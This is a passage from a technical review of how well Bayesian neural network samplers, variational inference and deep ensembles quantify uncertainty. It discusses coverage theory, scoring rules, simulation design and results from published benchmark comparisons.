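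The true function need not be a network or come from the prior. Under these conditions, the coverage of credible intervals for the function's average over the observed inputs approaches the right level as $n$ grows. With 10,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the 90% interval for that average is about 0.033 wide. A similar result holds for the average of the squared function if $\alpha$, the number of derivatives the function has, also exceeds $p/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. A function of ten inputs would therefore need more than five derivatives.

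These results do not cover the output at a single input, which is what a credible band shows, and Wang and Ročková list uncertainty about the whole function as future work. The theorem also does not cover the usual Gaussian prior on every weight, because that prior sets no weight to zero.

Even a credible interval for a summary of the function may need a correction. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) studies credible intervals for how much each input variable matters to the function. These intervals reach the stated coverage only after a shift that removes a bias. Without the shift, they never cover the true value, however well the sampler works.

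The theorem also describes only the limit of infinite data. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems for reversible diffusions* (2025) studies a model of random motion rather than a neural network, but its simulations suggest how slowly intervals can approach that limit. Over 250 repeated experiments, the 95% intervals for one quantity covered the truth 66% of the time and averaged 0.036 in length. Doubling the observation period raised coverage to 90% and reduced the average length to 0.021. Coverage can therefore improve as intervals shrink, if the error in the estimate at their centre shrinks faster.

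#### Whole functions instead of summaries

A credible ball is a credible set for the whole function. It contains every function within some distance of the posterior mean, with a radius just large enough to hold, say, 95% of the posterior probability. Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, tested such balls for a simplified Bayesian network. They trained an ordinary network on half of the data, froze every layer except the last, and computed the posterior of the last layer's weights from the other half.

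For each of two true functions, they simulated 1,000 data sets at four sample sizes from 1,000 to 50,000. The 95% credible ball never contained the true function. The average distance from the posterior mean to the true function was two to four times the ball's radius. Multiplying the radius by $\log n$, which is about 7 for the smallest data sets and 11 for the largest, raised coverage to between 93% and 100%. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{\log n}$ was not enough, as coverage for one of the functions was then 0.3% with 50,000 observations.

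Sampling error cannot explain these failures, because this posterior has an exact formula and Franssen and Szabó drew from it directly. A likely cause is that the posterior treats the frozen layers as certain, so it leaves out any error in what they learned. Coverage also falls faster for balls than for single intervals when the posterior is too narrow. If a function has 37 independent coefficients, about the number in the largest of these experiments, and the posterior spread of each is half what it should be, a 90% interval for one coefficient would still contain the true value 59% of the time, but a 95% ball for the whole function would contain the truth in only about one of 10,000 data sets.

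Bieringer and colleagues come closer to an ordinary Bayesian network in their work on the corrected batch version of MALA, which analyses networks with one hidden layer and a posterior over all the weights. They prove that if the true function is sufficiently smooth, with $d$ inputs and smoothness $\beta$, the diameter of the credible ball shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For a function of one input with one derivative, ten times as much data cuts this bound by just over half.

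The second result is a coverage guarantee for a different, larger ball. Its radius comes from measuring how far the sampled weights lie from a fixed reference point, converting this into a distance between functions, and multiplying by $\log n$. This ball contains the true function with the stated probability once $n$ is large enough. The ordinary credible ball has no such guarantee, and Bieringer and colleagues describe coverage for Bayesian networks as a longstanding open problem. The data barely constrain most weights individually, so a ball based on distances between weights is probably much larger than necessary. The proof also applies to standard MALA, so it gives no reason to expect better coverage from the corrected sampler.

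It is easier to guarantee coverage on average over the possible true parameter values than for every one of them. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) studies linear regressions in which the data are too weak to override the prior. Credible intervals in that setting reach their stated coverage on average if the prior matches the distribution that generated the coefficients. An analyst who uses an ordinary prior on a network's weights has no comparable guarantee, so has to measure coverage by simulation.

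### Comparing widths at matched coverage

Ranking methods by interval width only if their coverage matches the stated level works when one method clearly meets that level and the others clearly don't. The rule is harder to apply when one method covers 87% with narrow intervals and another covers 92% with slightly wider ones.

Coverage alone does not make an interval useful, because a wide enough interval can cover well around a bad prediction. Staber and Da Veiga tried ten step sizes for each sampler and recorded the one with coverage closest to the 95% target. A version of SGLD that rescales its steps reached 94%, but its predictions explained only 29% of the variance in the test labels. Another version also reached 94%, with predictions about a thousand times worse than always predicting the mean label.

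The interval score combines the two requirements in one number. For a 90% interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$S(L,U;y) = (U-L) + 20\,(L-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<L\} + 20\,(y-U)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>U\}$$

The interval score of a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the truth, and lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by the probability outside the interval, here 0.1. Moving the upper end outwards by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times as much if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the truth lies beyond the upper end more than one time in 20. The best upper end is the 95th percentile and, by the same argument, the best lower end is the 5th.

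Suppose the error of the central estimate follows a standard normal distribution. The correct 90% interval then extends 1.645 to either side of the estimate. The table compares this interval with ones half and twice as wide, and includes two other scores computed from the same forecasts.

| Assumed spread | Coverage | Width | Average penalty for misses | Interval score | Continuous ranked probability score | Log predictive density |
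|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 59% | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 0.61 | −2.23 |
| Correct | 90% | 3.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.56 | −1.42 |
| Double the true spread | 99.9% | 6.6 | 0.005 | 6.6 | 0.66 | −1.74 |

The interval score gives the correct width the best score and treats intervals that are too narrow or too wide as almost equally bad. Delaunoy argues that underestimating uncertainty does more harm in science than overestimating it, because underestimating can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while overestimating only leaves them unable to reject a wrong one. Anyone who shares this view should report coverage next to the score.

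The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution instead of one interval. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the true value, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|Y-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Lower scores are again better, and posterior samples are enough to estimate both averages. The score is a weighted average of interval scores over all levels, so it does not depend on choosing 90%. It is less sensitive to errors in the tails than the 90% interval score. Halving the spread raises the CRPS in the table by 8% and the interval score by 52%.

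The log predictive density measures how much probability the forecast gave to a held-out label. Sommer and colleagues average over $K$ chains with $S$ samples each, which gives

$$\text{LPD} = \log\left(\frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(y_*\mid x_*,\theta^{(k,s)}\big)\right)$$

A higher score is better. The average goes inside the logarithm because the forecast is a mixture of the sampled networks. Averaging the logarithms instead would score each network separately.

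The log predictive density penalizes overconfidence most heavily of the three, but it scores labels, so like held-out coverage it can miss errors in the spread of the mean output. In the example with an output spread of 0.24 and a noise of 0.5, halving the output spread lowers the average log predictive density by only 0.006. Comparing intervals for the mean output therefore requires a simulation, where the true function is known and the analyst can apply the interval score or the CRPS to it.

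### Designing the comparison

A fair test of a gradient-based sampler changes only the sampler and keeps the network, prior, noise model and temperature the same. Temperature is easy to overlook because some papers set it through a constant in front of the loss. Bieringer and colleagues illustrate their credible balls on a linear regression with 200 points and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Their setting for MALA corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about 0.71, so the credible balls are about seven times as large as a correctly specified model would give. All of them contained the truth in 100 simulations, as one would expect from balls of that size.

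The methods should also have equal computing budgets. Counting gradients is fairer than counting samples, since one sample can take anywhere from a fraction of a pass through the data to a thousand passes. The count has to include warm-up and tuning. Even with equal budgets, the comparison can be lopsided. With the 120,000 gradients that one MILE chain uses, NUTS could draw only about 17 samples after 100 warm-up samples. This is another reason to compare the methods both at a practical budget and after every chain has passed the convergence checks.

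The coverage of SGLD intervals can depend strongly on the step size. In Staber and Da Veiga's experiments, the step size that gave the most accurate predictions produced 95% intervals with 71% coverage. Another step size raised coverage to 97% and lowered the explained variance only from 96% to 93%. An analyst who picks the step size after seeing the coverage can make SGLD look overconfident or well calibrated. Analysts should instead choose the step size by a rule set in advance, or on simulated data sets not used in the final comparison.

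Each method also needs several runs on the same data set with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the batches and the sampler's noise, none of which affects the exact posterior. If the interval width varies by 10% between seeds, a 5% difference between single runs of two methods is not evidence that either method gives narrower intervals.

Coverage at a single level can be right by accident. Suppose a method's intervals are twice as wide as they should be at half of the inputs and 22% too narrow at the other half. Its average coverage is 90% at the 90% level but 61% at the 50% level. Checking levels such as 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% exposes such errors, though locating the ends of the interval at the most extreme levels takes many more posterior samples.

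### How many data sets

The number of simulated data sets determines how small a failure the test can detect. To tell a true coverage of $p_1$ from a stated coverage of $p_0$ with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the analyst needs about

$$R = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

independent data sets, with one interval counted per data set. For 90% against 85% this gives 316, so roughly 300. For 90% against 80%, 86 are enough.

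By this standard, the 500 training sets of Staber and Da Veiga are more than enough to detect a five-point difference in coverage at one input. The 100 data sets of Ries and colleagues would be too few, although averaging over many inputs in each data set reduces the noise. If coverage per data set has a standard deviation of 0.2, rather than the 0.3 of a single 90% interval, about 125 data sets are enough. A pilot run of 20 or 30 data sets gives a usable estimate of that standard deviation.

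Very small tests provide little information about coverage. Bieringer and colleagues also measured coverage for a network with 10,401 weights, using ten chains per sampler and credible balls that held 99.5% of the posterior probability. Every ball contained the true function, but even if each sampler's ten results were independent, they would be compatible with a true coverage as low as 74%.

For small networks, 316 NUTS runs take about 13 hours on one machine. Running every method on the same simulated data sets reduces the number of runs needed, because the measured difference in coverage between methods then varies less than the measured coverage of each. Like simulation-based calibration, this check is impractical for large networks, and coverage measured on a smaller network may not apply to them.

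### Equalizing coverage with held-out data

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals until they cover the right share of labels, which makes their widths comparable. It needs labelled examples that played no part in fitting the networks. One simple version for 90% prediction intervals goes as follows:

1. Set aside $m$ labelled examples before fitting.
2. For each of them, measure the distance from the label to the middle of its prediction interval, and divide by half the interval's width. A ratio above 1 means that the interval missed.
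3. Sort the ratios and take the one at position $0.9(m+1)$, rounded up. With 199 examples, this is the 180th smallest. Call it $q$.
4. Multiply the width of every new interval by $q$, keeping its middle in place.

If the new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the adjusted intervals contain at least 90% of new labels on average. This holds for any sampler and any model, even a wrong one. The average is over possible held-out sets as well as new labels. For a single set of 199 held-out examples, coverage is typically within about two percentage points of 90%.

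The analyst applies the procedure to each method separately and then compares the adjusted widths. A method whose intervals were narrow only because it was overconfident gets a $q$ above 1 and loses its advantage. $q$ and the original coverage also belong in the results, since the adjustment would otherwise hide a sampler's failure.

Conformal adjustment equalizes only marginal coverage, so the intervals may still be too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. It also calibrates against labels, so it can correct only prediction intervals. In the example where a method halves the output spread from 0.24 to 0.12, the adjustment widens the prediction intervals by about 8%, but the credible intervals would need to double in width.

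In a simulation, the analyst can apply the same idea to credible intervals, using the true function in place of the labels. Half of the simulated data sets determine the factor $q$ for each method, and the other half give the adjusted widths. The averages published by Ries and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. The deep ensemble's intervals had an average width of 0.09 and 48% coverage. If the errors were Gaussian and coverage were the same at every input, these intervals would have to be about 2.6 times as wide to cover 90%. Their average width would then be about 0.23, slightly more than the 0.22 of MCMC, which already covered 91%.

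## Narrower than what: comparisons where the truth is known

An analyst who knows the true function, or the true probability of each class, can check whether a narrow credible interval is justified. In the most complete test of this kind, MCMC gave narrower intervals than three alternatives and wider intervals than two others, which were overconfident.

### The Sandia simulation

Ries and colleagues generated their 100 two-class data sets by drawing points from two equally large Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, then transforming and rescaling them. They fitted networks with two layers of ten units by five methods, and also fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts its prior directly on functions instead of on weights. The deep ensemble, the bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout each used 100 sets of predictions.

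The table gives results for 90% credible intervals for the class probability. The last column estimates how wide each method's intervals would have to be to reach 90% coverage, using the same rough calculation as for the ensemble earlier.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Expected calibration error | Width rescaled to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
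| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Bootstrap | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 98% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Whether MCMC gives narrower intervals therefore depends on the method it is compared with, but its coverage was better than that of every other way of fitting the network.

The differences in coverage are much larger than the simulation's random error. Ries and colleagues report a "standard error" for each average, such as 0.17 for the coverage of variational inference, but these figures must be standard deviations between data sets. A standard error of 0.17 over 100 data sets would imply a standard deviation of 1.7, which is impossible for a number between 0 and 1. The true standard errors are a tenth as large, so the gap between MCMC's 91% coverage and the bootstrap's 84% is about ten standard errors.

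The difference in width between MCMC and the rescaled ensemble is within rounding error, since a width published as 0.09 could be anywhere from 0.085 to 0.095. MCMC's practical advantage is that its intervals needed no rescaling. Finding the ensemble's factor of 2.6 requires the true class probabilities, which an analyst with real data does not have.

Ries and colleagues say the ensemble is overconfident because its spread reflects only uncertainty in the optimization. The bootstrap, which takes the same amount of computation, came much closer to the stated coverage. In maps of interval width, the ensemble's intervals also widened more slowly with distance from the training data than MCMC's did.

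Variational inference gave intervals that were 73% wider than MCMC's on average but still missed the truth 41% of the time. Wide intervals miss that often only if many are centred in the wrong place or are wide at the wrong inputs. The higher calibration error suggests that at least some of the predicted probabilities were wrong. Coverage varied about four times as much between data sets as it did for MCMC, so the optimizer may have found poor solutions on some of them. Ries and colleagues think that other software or another variational algorithm might have done better.

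All of these results come from one simulator and a network with 151 weights, so they are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights, where MCMC might not converge at all.

### Which sampler produced the intervals

The simulation paper does not name its MCMC sampler, although it calls HMC the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. The best evidence for which sampler it used comes from an earlier study. *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images* (Ries, Adams and Zollweg, 2023) ran MCMC in NumPyro, a Python library whose usual sampler for such models is NUTS. The simulation most likely used NUTS too, which would make its MCMC gradient-based.

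Even so, the simulation does not compare samplers with and without the gradient, so it cannot show what the gradient itself contributes.

Variational intervals were also wide in the image study, which shows that they were not an artifact of the simulator. The network had three layers of ten units. It was trained on half of one simulated scene and tested on the other half under three atmospheres and at three times of day. MCMC took 21 minutes for two chains of 2,500 iterations, and variational inference took four seconds. In six of the nine test scenes, MCMC settled more than twice as many pixels as variational inference. This surprised Ries and his co-authors, who expected variational inference to understate uncertainty.

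The extra caution did not make the variational network more reliable. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the MCMC network detected 95% of the targets that filled a fifth of a pixel, and the variational network detected 25%, counting only the pixels that each method had settled. The variational network also needed considerable tuning by experts to reach this result, while MCMC worked on the first attempt.

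### Why variational intervals can be wider

Mean-field variational inference underestimates uncertainty in a network's weights, as textbooks usually warn, but it can overestimate uncertainty in the network's output. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this overestimate can occur in linear regression.

Take a regression with two weights, $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, in which each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Suppose the data are 50 observations, all at the input $(1,1)$, with noise of variance 1. The posterior is Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is

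$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 50\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}51&50\\50&51\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix}51&-50\\-50&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The data determine the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ precisely but contain no information about the difference. Each weight is therefore quite uncertain, with a variance of 0.505, but the two have a correlation of −0.98, so if one is too high, the other is too low by nearly the same amount.

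The variational approximation has to treat the weights as independent. Its best fit keeps the exact mean and gives each weight a variance of one over the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, here $1/51 = 0.0196$. This is the variance the weight would have if the other one were known. It is 26 times smaller than the correct value, so intervals for a single weight are about five times too narrow.

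At an input $x$, the variance of the output is $x^\top\Sigma x$ for the exact posterior. For the approximation it is $0.0196\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$.

| Input | Exact variance | Variational variance | Exact 90% interval width | Variational 90% interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, where the data lie | 0.0198 | 0.0392 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| $(1,-1)$, where there are no data | 2 | 0.0392 | 4.65 | 0.65 |

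The exact interval is 29% narrower than the variational one where the data lie, because the exact posterior lets the errors in the two weights cancel. Away from the data, it is seven times as wide as the variational one. No single factor can correct the variational intervals, because the variance must be halved at $(1,1)$ and multiplied by 51 at $(1,-1)$.

Odgers and colleagues show that the first row of the table is typical. Let $S$ be the diagonal covariance matrix of the variational approximation, $n$ the number of observations, $\sigma$ the noise standard deviation and $\alpha$ the prior standard deviation of each weight. Since $\Sigma^{-1} = X^\top X/\sigma^2 + I/\alpha^2$, where $X$ has one training input per row, the average excess of the variational variance over the exact one at the training inputs is

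$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top (S-\Sigma)\,x_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\Big[(S-\Sigma)\Big(\Sigma^{-1}-\frac{I}{\alpha^2}\Big)\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\alpha^2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \operatorname{tr}S\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

The second equality holds because $\operatorname{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1})$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1})$ both equal the number of weights. The last expression cannot be negative, because knowing the other weights never increases the variance of a Gaussian weight. In the example it is $(1.010-0.039)/50 = 0.0194$, which is the gap between 0.0392 and 0.0198.

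So the more the approximation understates the variance of the weights, the more it overstates the variance of the outputs at the training inputs. Exact inference will give narrower intervals on test inputs that resemble the training data. It will give wider intervals on test inputs that come equally from all directions, because the average variance over such inputs is proportional to $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ for the exact posterior and $\operatorname{tr}S$ for the approximation.

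The problem gets worse as the number of weights grows. Suppose there are 1,024 weights instead of two, and all 50 observations share one input, which has the same length as before and 1,024 equal components. The exact variance there is still 0.0198, but the variational variance rises to 1.82, close to the prior's 2. The variational interval is almost ten times as wide as the exact one.

Odgers and colleagues tested the effect on a curve-fitting problem with an exact answer. With 16 basis functions the variational intervals nearly matched the exact ones, but with 1,024 they were far too wide. For neural networks they offer only preliminary evidence. They fitted the same sine-shaped data with two variational networks, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals. They did not run HMC to show which network's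 intervals were closer to those of the exact posterior.

In a network the approximation can lose the mean as well, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. With standardized inputs, the best variational approximation sets the mean of every weight to zero once the number of hidden units exceeds

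$$\Big(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\Big)^2\,\frac{\lVert R\rVert^2}{d}$$

where $R$ is the vector of least-squares slopes and $d$ the number of inputs. With one input, 100 observations, unit noise variance and a slope of 1, the threshold is 10,000 units. Such a network predicts zero everywhere. Its intervals are about ten times as wide as those of the exact posterior, which would locate the slope to within about 0.1 either way.

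The theorem for linear regression probably explains part of the extra width in the Sandia simulation, where the test points presumably resembled the training data. It can't explain the 59% coverage, because in linear regression the variational intervals have the same centres as the exact ones. The network there had only ten units per layer, so the collapse to zero seems an unlikely cause too. Poor optimization is a simpler explanation for the misplaced centres.

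### Earlier comparisons

Two studies compared methods by coverage and width before the Sandia simulation, but both have weaknesses that matter to anyone citing them.

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) used HMC as the reference for judging ten other methods. In two one-dimensional regressions, they fitted a network with 50 hidden units to about 80 training points, with a gap in the inputs. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps and checked convergence with the weights' autocorrelation and trace plots (the weights' values against the iteration number). The first function, $0.1x^3$, is much smoother than functions typical of the prior, and the second, $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, fits the prior better. The table shows their 95% prediction intervals for HMC and five of the ten methods.

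| Method | Smooth function: width | Wavy function: coverage | Wavy function: width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 3.09 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 3.71 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | 2.06 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.12 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.12 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 3.24 | 46% | 1.67 |

HMC gave wider intervals than most of the other methods on both functions. On the wavy function, its intervals were wider than those of eight of the ten, and none had higher coverage.

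The three gradient-based samplers differed from each other more than HMC differed from the ensemble. SGLD's intervals were a third narrower than HMC's on the smooth function and a quarter narrower on the wavy one. Batch noise should have made them wider, so the chain had probably not travelled far enough in the 50,000 steps that Yao and colleagues kept. Stochastic-gradient HMC's intervals were too wide. SGLD's narrow intervals are not a success for gradient-based sampling, because they were narrower than the posterior's.

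All eleven methods had 100% coverage on the smooth function, but we can learn little about any of them from this. The label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, yet the predictions missed the test values by as little as 0.12 on average, so the test values evidently contained no noise. Prediction intervals that allow for noise then cover them easily. The narrower methods also had higher log predictive densities than HMC. Yao and colleagues conclude that such scores don't separate whether the prior suits the data from whether the method approximates the posterior.

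HMC's coverage on the wavy function was 86%, below the stated 95%. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from 200 test inputs and a single training set, and even an exact posterior is not guaranteed to reach 95% coverage for one fixed function.

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) reports a larger comparison on nine real regression data sets, with 20 splits of each. It tested no MCMC method, so it provides evidence only about the alternatives to MCMC. Averaged over the nine data sets, 95% intervals from variational inference covered 96% of the held-out labels, and those from a deep ensemble of 40 networks covered 63%. The variational intervals were about three times as wide, at 1.55 standard deviations of the label compared with 0.50 for the ensemble.

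Much of that gap comes from how Kompa and colleagues built the intervals. For the ensemble and dropout, they took percentiles of the network outputs, which gives a range for the mean output, and checked that range against noisy labels. The variational intervals evidently include the noise. On a data set of wine ratings, they were 2.7 standard deviations wide, close to the 3.2 of ordinary linear regression, while the ensemble's were 0.8 wide and covered 39% of the labels. Even a perfect ensemble would have failed this test, so the ensemble's 63% is not comparable with the 48% in the Sandia simulation, which Ries and colleagues measured against the true class probability.

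Kompa and colleagues also tested classifiers on altered images, where each method returned the smallest set of labels with a total probability of 95%. On rotated handwritten digits, variational inference's sets averaged 4.9 labels and included the right one 71% of the time, while the ensemble's averaged 2.1 labels and included it 52% of the time. On photographs, the ensemble included the right label more often than variational inference did for sets of the same size. Because the ranking of these methods changes between tests, "narrower than the alternatives" is an even vaguer claim.

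### Samplers against ensembles on real labels

Sommer and colleagues compared sampling with ensembles when they introduced MILE, the method that starts microcanonical chains from trained networks. They used six regression data sets, networks with two layers of 16 units, and three random splits into training and test data. The networks predict both the mean and the noise level at each input, and the intervals are for new labels. The calibration error is the root mean square difference between the stated coverage of the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals and the share of test labels that fell inside them.

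The last column below, calculated from the test set sizes, gives roughly the error a perfectly calibrated method would have by chance.

| Data set | Test labels | Deep ensemble | NUTS | MILE | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 62 | 25.3 points | 18.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 |
| Energy | 154 | 21.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Concrete | 206 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Airfoil | 301 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
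| Bikesharing | 3,476 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Protein | 9,146 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

MILE had a clearly smaller error than the ensemble on three data sets and about the same error on the other three. Sampling helped most on the energy data, where NUTS came close to the best possible result and the ensemble's coverage was off by more than 20 points.

The bikesharing and protein data have enough test labels to show the direction of the calibration errors. The ensemble was underconfident on bikesharing, so its intervals covered more labels than they should, but it was overconfident on protein. Both samplers tended to be slightly underconfident. In the protein row, the ensemble and the samplers have almost the same calibration error but err in opposite directions.

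Sommer and colleagues report no widths for these intervals. The coverage suggests that the samplers' intervals were narrower than the ensemble's on bikesharing and wider on protein. This is uncertain because the samplers' predictions were also more accurate, which raises coverage at any given width. On protein, the typical prediction error was 0.742 for the ensemble and 0.702 for MILE.

These tests compare prediction intervals with labels, so a network that overestimates the noise will look underconfident even if its posterior samples are exact. The 18.8 points for NUTS on the yacht data also show that a sampler that takes a lot of compute can be poorly calibrated on a small data set.

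### Coverage over resampled training sets

The benchmark of Staber and Da Veiga used 500 training sets per problem, so its results do not depend on the chance features of a single set. Two of its four artificial problems reuse the functions of Yao and colleagues. The networks had between 2,651 and 20,501 weights.

Neither the intervals nor the test values in this benchmark appear to include label noise. In the first problem, one Gaussian approximation explained 99% of the variance in the test values, yet its 95% intervals contained only 3% of them. With predictions that accurate, intervals that included the noise could hardly have missed so often. If the test values had been noisy, no method could have explained much more than 96% of their variance. The benchmark is therefore closer to testing credible intervals against the true function than its description in terms of labels suggests.

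The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals at whichever of ten step sizes gave the most accurate predictions, so the choice of step size does not depend on the coverage. The variance-reduced version of SGLD recomputes its full gradient every 100 steps.

| Method | $\cos 2x + \sin x$ | $0.1x^3$ | $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$ | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 71% | 70% | 89% | 19% |
| SGLD, variance-reduced | 91% | 91% | 88% | 39% |
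| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 99% | 96% | 80% | 10% |
| Deep ensemble of 200 networks | 88% | 74% | 82% | 20% |

Staber and Da Veiga found no method that reached 95% coverage throughout. The gradient-based samplers were better than the ensemble in some columns and worse in others. Stochastic-gradient HMC went from overcautious on the first problem to overconfident on the third. SGLD improved greatly on the first two problems once variance reduction removed much of its batch noise.

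The ensemble does better here than in the Sandia simulation, where 90% intervals covered the truth 48% of the time. In the first two problems, its predictions were also among the closest to those of a reference HMC run. But it undercovers in every column. Choosing the step size by coverage instead of accuracy would raise its coverage to between 94% and 96% on the first three problems, but this requires knowing the true function.

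In the last and hardest problem, the training inputs cover only 12 of the 34 units of the test range, so about two thirds of the test inputs lie in gaps or beyond the data. The true function is a network with weights drawn from the prior. Exact 95% credible intervals would cover the true function 95% of the time on average over many such draws. Coverage of 10% to 39% therefore suggests that the approximations failed and not the model, but it doesn't prove this, because Staber and Da Veiga drew only one function.

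HMC could have settled the question, but Staber and Da Veiga report no coverage for it. They ran three chains of 200 iterations and 10,000 leapfrog steps each, and used them only to measure how far the other methods were from the posterior. With 120 training points, each gradient takes little compute, so it would be feasible to repeat those runs over a few hundred training sets and several functions drawn from the prior.

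## What happens in larger networks

With real photographs or text, nobody knows the true probability of each class, so researchers cannot count how often a credible interval contains it. Studies of larger networks instead report accuracy, log predictive density and calibration on held-out labels. These measures test the average prediction of the sampled networks, so they give only indirect evidence about the intervals.

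### Full-batch HMC on an image classifier

Izmailov and colleagues came closest to an exact answer for a modern network. They sampled a 20-layer network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, using three HMC chains on 512 processors and keeping 240 samples from each chain. This took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for training one network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, because it makes the meaning of the likelihood unclear.

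They then measured how far the predictions of faster methods lie from HMC's. For $M$ test images and ten classes, the total variation distance between HMC's average probabilities $\hat p$ and another method's $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big|\hat p(k\mid x_m)-p(k\mid x_m)\big|$$

A distance of 0.1 means that, on a typical image, the two methods put a tenth of the probability on different classes.

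| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Total variation distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
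| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Even separate HMC chains differ by 0.074 in total variation, so no other method could be expected to score much below that. The paper's text wrongly ranks the ensemble ahead of SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC on this measure. The published numbers put it slightly behind both, though it does have a real advantage over variational inference.

HMC also had the best log predictive density, but its confidence was lower than its accuracy. It was also less confident than the single network, the ensemble and variational inference. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, and the single network was badly overconfident. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, as one would expect if batch noise widened SGLD's distribution.

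On CIFAR-10, the most exact sampler was more accurate than the ensemble, but its predictions were underconfident. This underconfidence contradicts the usual claim that gradient-based samplers give sharper and better calibrated uncertainty. The result applies to the average prediction, not to the credible intervals.

For some test images, the probability of the true class switched between near 1 and near 0 across successive HMC samples. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights favours networks that make confident predictions on nearly every input, and that averaging many overconfident networks can still give a well calibrated prediction. If 70% of the sampled networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70, but the 90% credible interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99. If many images behave like this, credible intervals from an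 accurate sampler will be very wide. The study shows only a few such images and does not report interval widths.

On the IMDB film reviews, HMC with 1,200 samples of a text classifier again had the best accuracy and log predictive density. Its expected calibration error was about the same as that of the other methods.

### Batch samplers against ensembles

Running 60 million passes is impractical for applications, so it is more useful to know how well samplers do with ordinary amounts of computation. Sommer and colleagues tested pSMILE, the microcanonical sampler that runs on batches, on two larger image classifiers. They used a convolutional network with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference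 between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Log predictive density | Brier score | Imagenette: accuracy | Log predictive density | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 0.155 | 76.9% | −0.986 | 0.337 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 0.126 | 76.4% | −0.782 | 0.333 |
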